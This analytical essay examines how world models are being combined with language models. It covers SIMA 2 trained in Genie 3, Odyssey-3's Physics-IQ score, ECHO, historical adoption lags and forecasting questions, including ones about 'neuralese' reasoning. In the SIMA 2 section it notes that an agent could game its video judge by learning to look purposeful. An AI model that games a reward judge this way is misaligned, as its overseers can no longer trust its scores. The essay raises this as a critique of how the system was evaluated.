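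Qualities like these are still properties of the simulator. The PAN team itself argued in *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) that existing benchmarks focus too narrowly on next-state prediction and visual fidelity. Its own benchmark also tests whether a model can follow multi-step instructions, which is closer to what a planning agent needs. However, a team that writes a benchmark and builds models for it has the same advantage the Qwen Team had with AgentWorldBench.

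PAN 2 is useful as evidence mainly because outsiders can experiment on it. The institute released the video model's weights and the full training and inference code under a license that permits almost any use. A university group could replace the language model's account with a false one, measure how often a planning agent changes its choice, and publish the result without asking permission. Nobody outside Google can run an equivalent experiment on Genie 4.

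### SIMA 2: a Gemini agent that practices in generated worlds

SIMA 2 is an agent that plays video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) built it by further training a Gemini Flash-Lite model, mainly on recordings of people playing. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. The model writes its reasoning, its replies to the user and its keystrokes in a single stream of text, and a program converts the keystrokes into game controls.

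Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 percent of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 percent, even after considerable work on the prompts. These 2025 models had learned a great deal about the world from text and images, but that did not enable them to act competently. Newer models may do better. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to human players on many kinds of task. Some of its skill also transferred to games it had never trained on. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 task categories, compared with two for SIMA 1.

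The project used Genie 3 to generate worlds where SIMA 2 could practice. In each round, one Gemini model proposed a task, SIMA 2 attempted it, and another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. The researchers used urban scenes for practice, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and kept natural landscapes for testing. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on more than half of the tasks in the landscapes.

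The world model did improve a language-based agent, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of scenery. But the test worlds, like the training worlds, all came from Genie 3, so the experiment can't show whether the practice helps in an ordinary game or a real street. The judge that scored the tests was also the same kind of model that had supplied the training rewards, so an agent could have raised its score by learning to look purposeful on video. The researchers had adjusted the judge to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Human raters, whom the team used for other tests, could have settled the matter, as could a second agent given the same amount of practice in conventional games.

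The frames that SIMA 2 receives from Genie 3 show its present surroundings. SIMA 2 does not use a simulator to preview the results of actions it is considering. Of the four arrangements set out at the beginning, this is training in simulation, with a video model in place of a language model as the simulator.

The project also found that training a general model to act as an agent weakened some of its other abilities. After both stages of training, SIMA 2 scored 8.4 percent lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4 percent lower on competition mathematics and 19.5 percent lower on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team describes the losses as minor. They may be minor for a game companion, but a company would hardly accept a drop of almost a fifth on science questions in its leading general model. Google DeepMind can avoid the losses by keeping the models separate,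 and it also tried this arrangement, with Gemini Pro sending SIMA 2 written instructions at intervals. If other combinations cause similar losses, the leading models may use separate world models for some time before the two are merged.

### Odyssey-3 and the limits of a physics score

Odyssey, a Californian start-up, starts with a world model, Odyssey-3, which generates video frame by frame from a text description and the user's commands. The company then trains separate controllers that translate the model's predictions into commands for robots, cars and game characters. *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени* (2026) reports that 20 hours of data were enough to adapt the model to driving on Indian roads. According to Inc. Russia, a controller trained on about two hours of recordings from the game Grand Theft Auto V also worked in Red Dead Redemption 2 without further training.

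These examples suggest that the model's representations are useful for control. The company has not published the comparison that would confirm this, which would give the same controller the output of a video encoder that was never trained to predict. The system uses language only to describe the world to generate or, in one demonstration, an agent's task. No general language model uses the forecasts to make decisions.

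Odyssey's most prominent result is the Pro version's score of 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, the best published at the time. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) revises an earlier benchmark made from films of 66 real experiments, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck. A model receives a description and the beginning of a film, as either a single frame or a three-second clip, and must generate the next five seconds.

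No two takes of an experiment are identical, so the researchers filmed each one twice and used the difference between the takes as a ceiling. Three measures compare where movement occurs, when it occurs and how strong it is, each as an overlap between 0 and 1. A fourth, the mean squared error (MSE), compares the pixels. If v is the generated video's result on a measure and r is the second take's result, the score for one film is

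s = ¼ [ min(1, r_MSE / v_MSE) + Σ min(1, v_k / r_k) ],

where the sum runs over the three overlap measures k. Suppose the movement in the two real takes overlaps by 0.6 and the generated movement overlaps with the first take by 0.3. The model then gets half the credit for that measure. The benchmark averages s over 198 films, and Odyssey reports the average on a scale of 0 to 100.

Small changes in procedure can alter such a score considerably. When Rädsch and colleagues corrected ambiguous descriptions and removed irrelevant movement from the reference films, 4 of the 15 possible pairs in their comparison of six models changed order, and the top model fell to third. Inc. Russia points out that Odyssey's 66.1 came from a single run in which a selection method picked one of eight generated videos for each film. The benchmark's rules call for four runs and a standard deviation. Without selection,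 the average over four runs was 63.4, which is still a strong result. A robot could also generate eight possible futures and pick one, but it would need eight times the computation and a selection method that works without knowing the answer.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight video models on 40 tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics and electromagnetism, measuring quantities such as positions and angles in the videos they produced. It found that temporal coherence was a poor proxy for passing the physical tests, because a video can look consistent from frame to frame and still break physical laws.

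Neither benchmark measures any of the seven signs. In Physics-IQ Verified, the model predicts how an experiment will continue, but no agent chooses or compares actions. A high score means a world model might be worth consulting, but a rising score is not progress in combining world models with language models.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the seven signs to three of these systems and to ECHO, the method that trains a terminal agent to predict the replies to its own commands. "Shown" means a published experiment or design establishes that the sign is present, and "claimed" means the developer asserts this without a test. "Absent" means the system as described lacks the sign. "Undisclosed" means there is too little public information to tell.

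| Sign | Genie 4 with Gemini | PAN 2 | SIMA 2 with Genie 3 | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed channel or shared weights | Shown (captions and video) | Shown (open code) | Shown (video and keystrokes) | Shown (one network) |
| Information flows both ways | Claimed | Claimed | Shown | Shown in training, absent in use |
| Simulation consulted when it helps | Absent | Undisclosed | Absent | Absent |
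| Decisions change with the prediction | Claimed, for plans inside the simulation | Claimed | Absent | Undisclosed |
| Ablation lowers task success | Undisclosed | Claimed (shown for the first PAN) | Undisclosed | Shown |
| Transfer to unseen environments | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Shown, between simulated worlds | Shown, for new terminal tasks |
| Default use in leading general models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Undisclosed |

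Some of these marks are debatable. SIMA 2 gets "undisclosed" for the ablation because the comparison before and after practice in Genie 3 had no control group that practiced the same amount elsewhere, though a more generous reader could mark it "shown". ECHO's ablation is the cleanest in the table, since the two training runs differed only in the prediction loss, but the benefit of that loss nearly vanished in models that had already learned from demonstrations.

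None of the systems in the table consults its simulation, although Zhou and colleagues have trained a research model to do this. Genie 4 runs when a user starts it, and SIMA 2 and ECHO have nothing to consult while they act. The table also shows little overlap between the systems with a visible exchange between models and those with a tested benefit. Genie 4 has the most elaborate exchange, but no published test measures what it contributes. ECHO's benefit has been tested, but it involves no such exchange.

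Google offers Genie 4 to developers separately from the Gemini models that answer ordinary questions. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Jack Parker-Holder, a Genie researcher, says he thinks world models are at an early stage, like language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, and expects a few large players to emerge. According to the article, companies use the name "world model" for such different systems that direct comparison is hardly possible.

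### What secrecy does to the evidence

Companies publish many demonstrations and few ablations. They can choose their best result for a demonstration, but an ablation takes extra training runs or tests, may reveal how a product works, and may show that an advertised component contributes nothing. An outsider should expect this pattern whether or not the systems are integrated.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much each kind of publication should count. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a product is integrated. Companies with an integrated product publish an impressive demonstration 95 percent of the time, and companies without one do so 60 percent of the time, by choosing good examples. A demonstration then raises the estimate only to 28 percent. Suppose also that companies with an integrated product publish a convincing ablation 30 percent of the time, and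 companies without one do so 3 percent of the time, through error or a poor control. An ablation alone then raises the estimate from 20 to 71 percent. The absence of an ablation lowers it only to 15 percent, because most companies with integrated products don't publish one either.

An outsider can therefore credit integration too early, on the strength of a video like the checkers game, or notice it too late. Integration through joint training is easy to miss because an agent trained with ECHO's loss issues commands like any other agent and never displays a forecast. Several companies could already be using such a loss. If a leading company had added one to its standard training last spring, its customers would have seen an agent that made fewer mistakes in a terminal, and would probably have attributed this to a larger model or better data.

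Outside tests are hard to repeat when a model runs only on its owner's computers. Rädsch and colleagues found that OpenAI's video model Sora 2 performed notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025. A company can change a model, or the software around it, without changing its name, and a researcher who tests the system before and after can't tell whether the model or the software changed. With open weights such as PAN 2's, anyone can repeat a test on exactly the same model.

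Developers can still run some experiments through Genie 4's interface. Because it accepts text instructions while a world is running, they could try the glued checkers piece, or request the same scene with correct and contradictory captions and compare the results. They can't disconnect the Gemini models behind it. Google could supply the missing evidence without revealing its training methods by reporting an agent's success rate on the same tasks with Genie's forecasts, with forecasts taken from a different task, and with no forecasts.

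## How long earlier combinations of AI methods took

Researchers have joined separate AI methods many times before, and the time those combinations took gives a starting estimate for language models and world models. The estimate depends heavily on which events one dates, so the definitions have to come before the cases:

1. First working demonstration: one system contains both parts and performs a task with them.
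2. First clear win: the combined system beats systems that have only one of the parts, on a test that other research groups also use.
3. Routine use: a leading product or program includes the combination as standard, either switched on by default or open to all its regular customers.

A paper's date is that of its first public version, and a product's date is the month when its regular customers could first use it. The sample includes combinations that had not reached routine use by December 2026, recorded with the time that had passed by then, because leaving them out would make the typical lag look shorter than it is.

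### Learned judgment and search in board games

A game program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it needs a way to judge the positions where its search stops. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. After each move, the program adjusted its neural network so that its estimate for the previous position moved closer to its estimate for the new one. Version 1.0, tested in late 1991, picked the move that led to the position it rated highest. Version 2.0 added a search two turns deep and debuted at a tournament in 1992.

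Version 1.0 lost about 0.25 points per game against top players, and version 2.0 lost about 0.18. It's unclear how much the combination contributed to the smaller loss, because version 2.0 had also trained for much longer and faced different opponents.

Backgammon suited this method unusually well. The dice create several hundred possible continuations per turn, so no computer could search deeply, and evaluating positions well mattered more. Chess has only 30 to 40 moves per turn, and deep search with a handwritten evaluation worked well enough that programmers had less need for a learned one. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, too many for deep search, and researchers believed that a good evaluation was out of reach.

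In January 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported that AlphaGo, which combined the two methods, had won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, all of which relied on search without deep networks. It also won at least 95 percent of its games against versions of itself that lacked some of its parts. Experts had expected a computer to need at least another decade to beat a professional player.

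Chess programs adopted learned evaluation later, once it took little computation to run. In September 2020 Stockfish, a leading free chess program, made a small neural network its default way of judging positions. The network runs on an ordinary processor because a typical chess move changes only part of the calculation. *Stockfish NNUE* notes that the network roughly halved the speed of the search but made the program stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* put the gain at more than 80 Elo points, or a score of about 61 percent against the old version.

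### Learned dynamics and planning

*First Results With Dyna* (Sutton, 1990) presented the agent that learned from both real and imagined experience, a year before the paper that researchers usually cite for it. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the agent in a maze of 54 squares. After each real step, it practiced up to 100 imagined steps in its learned model. With 100 imagined steps, it usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip, and it learned far more slowly without any.

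The maze was small enough for the agent to store every square in a table, and the agent always had access to its location. Sutton listed both as limitations. For larger environments, researchers needed a network that could predict what would happen next, and its errors led to bad plans.

MuZero got around this in November 2019 by predicting only the quantities needed for its search, such as which move looks best. Its model turns the screen or board into a hidden state and makes these predictions from it. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real board, so the agent can learn whatever internal rules make its plans work. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports the best results on Atari video games up to that time and superhuman play in the three board games. Before that, planning programs had led in board games, while programs without a model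 had led on Atari.

MuZero has had at least one practical use, video compression. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work on this, and Google tried it on part of YouTube's traffic in 2022. But 36 years after Dyna, planning with learned dynamics is still not a standard part of leading AI products.

### Additions to language models

Five other combinations attached something to a neural network that produces text.

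**Images.** In November 2014 Google researchers published *Show and Tell*, in which one network summarized a photo and another wrote a caption from the summary. By May 2015, networks given both a picture and a question about it scored higher on a new test than networks given only the question. These systems gave short answers, and each had been trained for one task. In April 2022 DeepMind presented Flamingo, which connected an image encoder to a large language model and could take on new tasks from a few examples. OpenAI opened image input to paying ChatGPT customers in September 2023 under the name GPT-4V. Google's Gemini (December 2023) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) were trained on text and images together.

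**Human preferences.** In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two clips looked better. OpenAI applied the method to language in September 2019, but the model learned to summarize articles by copying whole sentences, which the people comparing summaries had tended to reward. A year later, after OpenAI gave the people making the comparisons more careful instructions, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that readers preferred to those of a model nine times larger trained only on examples. OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT, which became the default for its paying developers in January 2022, and released ChatGPT that November.

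**Retrieval.** Google's REALM, from February 2020, looked up passages of Wikipedia before answering a question. It outperformed a language model about thirty times its size that answered without looking anything up. Companies built products on a simpler version, which pastes search results into the model's input and requires a model that can make sense of them. Microsoft previewed one such product, its Bing chatbot, in February 2023 and dropped the waiting list in May.

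**Tools.** OpenAI's WebGPT, from December 2021, used a text-based web browser and gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 alone. ChatGPT plugins began as a small trial in March 2023 and reached all paying subscribers in May. OpenAI retired the plugins in 2024 but kept the underlying method, in which a model writes a request and a program carries it out.

**Robot control.** In Google's SayCan, from April 2022, a language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, and a second model estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at it. The robot performed the skill for which the two scores had the highest product. RT-2, from July 2023, represented the robot's movements as tokens, so one network could be trained on both web pages and robot recordings. It succeeded 90 percent of the time on a public test of pushing blocks as instructed, compared with 77 percent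 for the best earlier system. Many leading research robots now use such models, but most robots in factories and warehouses don't, so the combination is not yet in routine use.

### Two combinations that stalled

DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, published in October 2014, gave a neural network a separate memory that it could read and write. Every operation was differentiable, so training could adjust how the network used the memory along with everything else. By March 2015, a related design was answering questions about short stories better than an ordinary recurrent network. But these systems were slow and difficult to train, partly because they had to read and write one step at a time. The Transformer, introduced in June 2017, took over much of the external memory's intended role. It lets a network look up any earlier part of its input directly and processes a whole training text at once.

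Neural module networks, introduced in November 2015, analyzed the grammar of a question to decide how to assemble small specialized networks, such as one that finds objects and one that counts them. In April 2017 a version of this idea nearly halved the error rate on CLEVR, a test of reasoning about pictures of simple shapes. Five months later a conventional network without modules scored about 98 percent on the same test, and researchers' interest shifted to other methods.

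Neither idea vanished completely. Attention in a Transformer resembles how the memory found stored items by their content, and language models that write short programs to call image tools resemble module networks. Counting these descendants as the same combinations would leave no outright failures in the sample, but it would stretch the definitions, because both dropped the part that made the original distinctive.

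### The lags

All lags are in years. "Over" marks a case that is still waiting.

| Combination | Demonstration | Clear win | Routine use | Demonstration to win | Win to routine use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned evaluation and game search | 1992 | Jan 2016 | Sep 2020 | 24 | 4.7 | 28 |
| Learned dynamics and planning | 1990 | Nov 2019 | – | 29 | over 7.1 | over 36 |
| Images and language | Nov 2014 | May 2015 | Sep 2023 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
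| Human preferences and language | Sep 2019 | Sep 2020 | Jan 2022 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Retrieval and language | Feb 2020 | Feb 2020 | May 2023 | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tools and language | Dec 2021 | Dec 2021 | May 2023 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Language and robot control | Apr 2022 | Jul 2023 | – | 1.3 | over 3.4 | over 4.7 |
| Networks with external memory | Oct 2014 | Mar 2015 | – | 0.4 | over 11.8 | over 12.2 |
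| Neural module networks | Nov 2015 | Apr 2017 | – | 1.4 | over 9.7 | over 11.1 |

The five combinations that reached routine use took a median of 3.3 years in total, with a range from 1.4 to 28. The median for all nine is at least 8.8 years, and the exact figure depends on when, if ever, the other four reach routine use.

Most combinations produced a clear win quickly, after a median of one year. The two exceptions began around 1990, when neural networks were tiny. A clear win did not reliably predict further progress, since the two combinations that stalled had each produced one within 18 months.

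The choice of start date can matter as much as the choice of cases. Tesauro cites his own earlier work and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which in 1959 was already searching ahead and improving its evaluation with experience. Sutton lists results with learned models and planning going back to 1981. Researchers were matching photos with sentences by 2010. In 2017, they were training agents on human preferences and pairing a search of Wikipedia with a network that read the results. The second row below uses these dates.

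| Definition | Median of cases that reached routine use | Median of all nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 3.3 | at least 8.8 |
| Earlier start dates | 6.2 | at least 11.1 |
| Clock starts at the first clear win | 3.3 | at least 4.7 |
| A limited trial or niche product counts as routine use | about 3 | about 3 |
| The product must use the combination without being asked | 3.8 | at least 8.8 |

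The looser definition of routine use makes the biggest difference. It includes the YouTube trial of MuZero, Google's early tests of Gemini models in partners' robots in 2025, and the commercial backgammon programs that used neural networks by the mid-1990s, so seven of the nine cases count as finished. The stricter definition makes little difference, because ChatGPT began choosing automatically when to browse or run code in November 2023, only six months after OpenAI offered these features to all subscribers.

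Changing one debatable date can also change a median. If Flamingo counts as the clear win for images instead of the 2015 picture questions, the median time from win to routine use among the finished cases falls from 3.3 years to 1.4.

The table also makes recent progress look faster than it may be. A combination first demonstrated in 2020 can have a completed lag of at most about seven years, even if similar combinations usually take longer. The short lags of recent cases are partly real, but they also reflect the absence of slower cases that have not finished yet.

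### What larger studies of adoption found

The nine cases were chosen because people remember them, so they can't be used to estimate how often new ideas fail to catch on. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, provides a better basis for that estimate. Pan counted 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general method for training language models with reinforcement learning, then searched seven open-source training frameworks for those methods. Only 37 of the methods, or 2.3 percent, appeared in any of the frameworks. Seven appeared in three or more, and one had become an unconditional default.

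Frameworks added methods after a median of about 30 days, and added one, GSPO, after three. The median doesn't show how readily the field adopts new ideas, because it leaves out the methods that were not added, which were almost all of them. Maintainers publicly declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of these, and most were never discussed. The share of methods added within 180 days fell from 6.9 to 1.3 percent because the number of papers grew while frameworks still added only five to seven methods from each quarter's papers.

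These are mostly small changes to one part of a training program, so 30 days is too short an estimate for joining two kinds of model. That estimate may be closer for joint training like ECHO's, which adds a single term to an existing loss. Even then, inclusion in a framework only makes a method available, and the one default out of 1,598 shows that being available is far from being routinely used.

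*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists and dates 36 innovations behind the initial training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Based on those dates, the median innovation was 3.4 years old when Meta described Llama 3 in July 2024 and 2.4 years old when DeepSeek-V3 appeared that December. DeepSeek itself invented five of the 17 innovations listed for its model. Without those five, the median age rises to 3.2 years, so a company seems to adopt its own ideas sooner than other people's.

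These ages are close to the 3.3 years in the table and share its weakness, because Barnett's list includes only methods that survived and omits others, such as external memory and module networks. The ages also overstate the time to first use, since developers had been using the Transformer in large models for years before Llama 3.

A study that allowed for papers nobody had yet taken up found longer lags. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (2025) followed 200,000 papers published from 1980 to 2022. It estimated that papers on computer vision and language processing took about five years to lead to public code, and that papers took 10 to 15 years to lead to patents. On average, only 11.6 percent of papers from the conferences it covered reached a code repository. Patents are a poor measure of use in AI, where many methods spread without them,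 but the five-year figure fits the pattern of longer lags when unsuccessful cases are included.

Research interest and practical use can also grow independently. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tracked topics across 80,814 conference papers. Five prominent topics surged one to three years after they first appeared in noticeable numbers. They then wrote a rule for spotting such topics early and tested it on later data. The rule flagged 71 topics in 2022, of which 19 at least tripled in the next three years. The other 52, including federated learning, grew for a while and leveled off.

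Their counts for retrieval show that the number of papers can be a misleading guide to when a method came into use. Retrieval appeared in one paper in 2023, 22 in 2024 and 97 in 2025, so the surge came after Bing had already offered it to the public. The counts rely on keywords and miss earlier papers that used other words for the same idea. The counts for world models rose from 4 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

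Two other studies suggest that adoption is speeding up. *Innovation adoption* (2021) found that the take-off stage in citations of well-known algorithms had shortened in recent years. According to *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), scientists' use of language models released between 2019 and 2022 peaked about 43 months after release, and use of newer models peaked sooner. But switching to a newer language model takes much less work than combining two kinds of system, and the newest models have had little time to reach a late peak.

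### Why some combinations were fast

Four explanations are common: computing power, a shared representation, data that connects the two parts, and commercial demand. Nine cases are too few to measure how much each one matters, but they are enough to rule out some simple versions of these explanations.

Computing power clearly held back the oldest combinations. The best TD-Gammon network without handmade inputs had 40 hidden units, while a distributed version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Small experiments can also hide a method's value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with the LSTM, the recurrent network they replaced, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and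 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate a ratio of about 77 at the amounts of computing used in 2017.

The last figure is extrapolated from networks with at most 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, a laboratory could test a combination on small models, see little benefit and drop it too early. A laboratory could also overestimate a combination's benefit by testing it on models that have not learned from demonstrations, since ECHO's advantage nearly disappeared in models that had.

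Computing power does not explain everything, though. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Computing budgets have grown enormously since 2014, but researchers have not returned to the Neural Turing Machine. Stockfish's case depended on reducing the computation needed to run the network, not on buying more hardware.

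**A shared representation** only partly explains why some combinations took less time than others. The three fastest, with preferences, retrieval and tools, all joined text to text, and RT-2 succeeded after its designers turned movements into tokens. But the memory networks of 2015 stalled even though they also read and answered in text and their parts could be trained together end to end. A common format makes a combination easier to build, but people have no reason to keep the combination if a simpler network does as well. The need for a common format favors simulated terminals over robots, because a terminal's replies are already text.

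**Data that connects the parts** has the most direct experimental support. When Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's evaluation network on recorded human games, it memorized the outcomes. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then trained the same network with the same method on one position from each of 30 million games that the program played against itself. The error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

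The evidence for a broader version of this argument is weaker. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, examined six famous advances from 1994 to 2015. At the time of each advance, the main algorithm was on average about 18 years old, while the dataset was less than three years old. The essay suggests that data had been the bottleneck. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* also attributes all four big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data.

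All six of Wissner-Gross's cases were successes, so the comparison leaves out large datasets that led to no advance. Researchers also tend to use the newest data and computers available. The computers in those six cases were probably recent too, so the same reasoning would make them the bottleneck. The essay does show that an algorithm's age is a poor guide to how soon it will succeed. Data is nonetheless the obstacle that a company can most easily pay to remove, as OpenAI did by hiring people to compare answers. Recordings of robots cost more to collect than recordings of terminals, and robot control is one of the unfinished cases.

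Commercial demand best explains when these methods reached routine use. The four successful additions to language models were first demonstrated over seven years, from November 2014 to December 2021, but all four reached routine use within 20 months, between January 2022 and September 2023. Once language models were good enough to sell, companies added whatever already worked. In these cases, the lag from first demonstration to routine use depended mostly on how early the method was demonstrated. Image captioning therefore looks slow and tool use looks fast, even though customers got them within months of each other.

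The four cases are therefore not independent. OpenAI or its partner Microsoft was the first to bring each combination into routine use, and a single system, WebGPT, combined retrieval, tool use and training on human preferences. The five finished lags in the table are closer to two separate histories, one of language model products and one of board games, so an estimate based on them should be much less certain than one based on five independent data points.

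Combining methods quickly doesn't always require demand. Volunteers develop Stockfish and give it away. Within weeks of adding the neural network to the program's main code, they replaced an evaluation that experts had refined for years. Their public testing system plays tens of thousands of games to compare two versions, so they could settle whether the network helped by testing it. Developers of agents with world models have plenty of demand but no test that is as easy to run and as decisive.

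## Forecasting the next technical milestones

A useful forecast needs a deadline, a threshold and a kind of document that can settle the answer. Nobody can check a prediction that language models and world models will have merged by 2028, for example, without first agreeing on what counts as a merger. Company labels won't help, since AMI Labs' chief executive, LeBrun, expected every company to call itself a world model within six months to raise money, according to Robo Rhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong*.

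### Four questions with definite answers

| Milestone | Deadline | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in a leading agent | End of 2027 | Removing a learned world model, or leaving the prediction task out of training, costs a leading laboratory's main agent at least 5 points on a named public benchmark | The laboratory's own paper or technical report, with equal training for both versions |
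| Forecasts that change decisions | End of 2027 | Swapping a world model's forecasts for false ones changes an agent's decisions at least 10 points more often than rerunning it with the same forecasts, and lowers its success | A paper by a group that did not build the world model, with at least 500 decisions per condition |
| Robots that follow a changed instruction | End of 2027 | A robot model that learned to predict succeeds in at least 50% of attempts at LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, and 10 points more often than the same model without prediction | A paper with public code and no training on the changed tasks |
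| Default use | End of 2028 | The standard version of a leading general model learned to predict its environment's replies to actions, or consults a learned world model before acting | The developer's documentation or technical report |

In the first question, "main agent" means the general model that the laboratory sells for agent work. Without this restriction, ECHO might already have resolved the question, because it raised a weak model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by more than five points.

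A five-point drop can also arise by chance. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so five attempts at each give 445 results. If two equally good agents succeed about half the time and their attempts are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 445), or 3.4 points. The question should require a drop of at least twice the standard error. A five-point drop would meet that threshold with about 800 attempts per agent, or nine at each task.

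"Leading" needs a definition too. *Long list of AI questions* applies it to any laboratory that, in the last two years, has performed a training run with at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest ever. That would probably include Alibaba, which has already trained large models to predict environments and published its methods. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, a question on the prediction market site Manifold, uses a stricter test, under which a model has to be among the best three to five by general agreement. The estimates below use the stricter test. For disputed cases, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a resolution council, a panel that agrees in advance to make the judgment.

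Forecasting questions about benchmark scores also have to specify the test procedure. If a question had asked whether any model would score 65 on Physics-IQ Verified by the end of 2026, the answer would depend on whether videos could be selected, because Odyssey-3 passed that mark only with the selected videos that Inc. Russia described.

The second question uses the swapped-forecast experiment described earlier. If about 30 percent of decisions change, 500 decisions per condition give a standard error of roughly three points in the difference between conditions, so chance would rarely produce a ten-point gap. The third question builds on Kapoor and colleagues' test with changed instructions, in which no model reached 25 percent.

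### Wording a question about a network's architecture

Forecasters have already tried to write questions about "neuralese recurrence", a change inside the network itself. Language models normally reason by writing tokens and reading them back. With neuralese recurrence, a network also feeds its internal activations back into earlier layers, so part of its reasoning never becomes text.

Forecasters on the site Metaculus have estimated when a model of this kind will first reach the public. In August 2025, *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had 13 forecasters and a median of June 19, 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to September 2028. By November, it had 49 forecasters and a median of December 1, 2027. The median moved more than five months later in about three months, and both forecasts drew on few people.

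The title alone does not settle what counts as recurrence, so Manifold's market defines it in its rules. An activation must be able to pass through part of the network any number of times without becoming a token. A model that feeds back activations this way still counts if it also writes tokens, but a model whose every loop runs through tokens does not, even if nobody can understand the tokens. The model must also be in real use by the public or inside a laboratory, not just in testing.

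A looser market, Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, depends mainly on whether people can follow the model's thinking, so unreadable tokens could count. But it also requires the model to have millions of users, which excludes one used only inside a laboratory. Its 22 traders put the chance at 70 percent by the end of 2030, while the market with the detailed definition stood at 87 percent for the start of that year. If both markets described the same event, the later deadline should have the higher probability, though the two figures may date from different months.

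Secrecy can also affect how such questions resolve. In Metaculus' *By May 15, 2025, will there be a frontier reasoning model* (2025), 14 forecasters gave an 18 percent chance that such a model would be "publicly and unambiguously known" to do much of its reasoning in something other than natural language. The question resolved No, but it would also have resolved No if a company had built such a model and kept it secret. The questions above about a leading agent and about default use have the same weakness, because their outcomes depend on what companies disclose as well as on the technology. The swapped-forecast question largely avoids this problem, since anyone can experiment on PAN 2.

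### An illustrative estimate from earlier combinations

The fourth question is close to the definition of routine use in the table of historical lags, so that table can supply a starting estimate. Let S(t) be the share of the nine earlier combinations that were still unfinished t years after their first demonstration. If a new combination has already waited a years, the chance that it finishes within the next h years is

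1 − S(a + h) / S(a).

Three combinations reached routine use after 1.4, 2.3 and 3.3 years, so S, the estimated share not yet in routine use, falls from 1 to 8/9, then 7/9, then 6/9. The next one took 8.8 years. The four that have not reached routine use, including the two that stalled, count as unfinished throughout.

The start date for language models with world models is debatable. RAP, which planned by having a language model predict states, appeared in May 2023, 3.5 years ago. But one could argue that joint training during reinforcement learning is a different method, and that its clock started with ECHO in May 2026, 0.6 years ago. With the later date, the chance of routine use within two years is

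1 − S(2.6) / S(0.6) = 1 − (7/9) / 1 = 22 percent.

With the earlier date it is 1 − S(5.5) / S(3.5) = 1 − (6/9) / (6/9), which is zero.

| Method | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts with RAP | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clock starts with ECHO | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| Constant rate, all nine combinations | 5% | 9% | 21% |
| Constant rate, the seven since 2014 | 9% | 17% | 37% |

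The zeros appear because none of the nine combinations finished between 3.3 and 8.8 years. They are not credible estimates, since a tenth case could easily fill that gap. The lower two rows avoid this problem by assuming that an unfinished combination has the same chance of finishing each year. Five of the nine combinations finished over a total of 107.8 years of waiting, which gives a rate r of 0.046 per year. The chance of finishing within h years is then 1 − e^(−rh). Leaving out the two combinations from around 1990 doubles the rate.

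The constant rate also has a drawback, because it treats a method that has just appeared the same as one that researchers gave up on a decade ago. All four rows also rely on a small, selective sample. This illustrative calculation supports a starting estimate of between 5 and 25 percent for routine use by the end of 2028, and any single figure taken from it depends mainly on the choice of start date.

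### AMI Labs' schedule and an outside forecast

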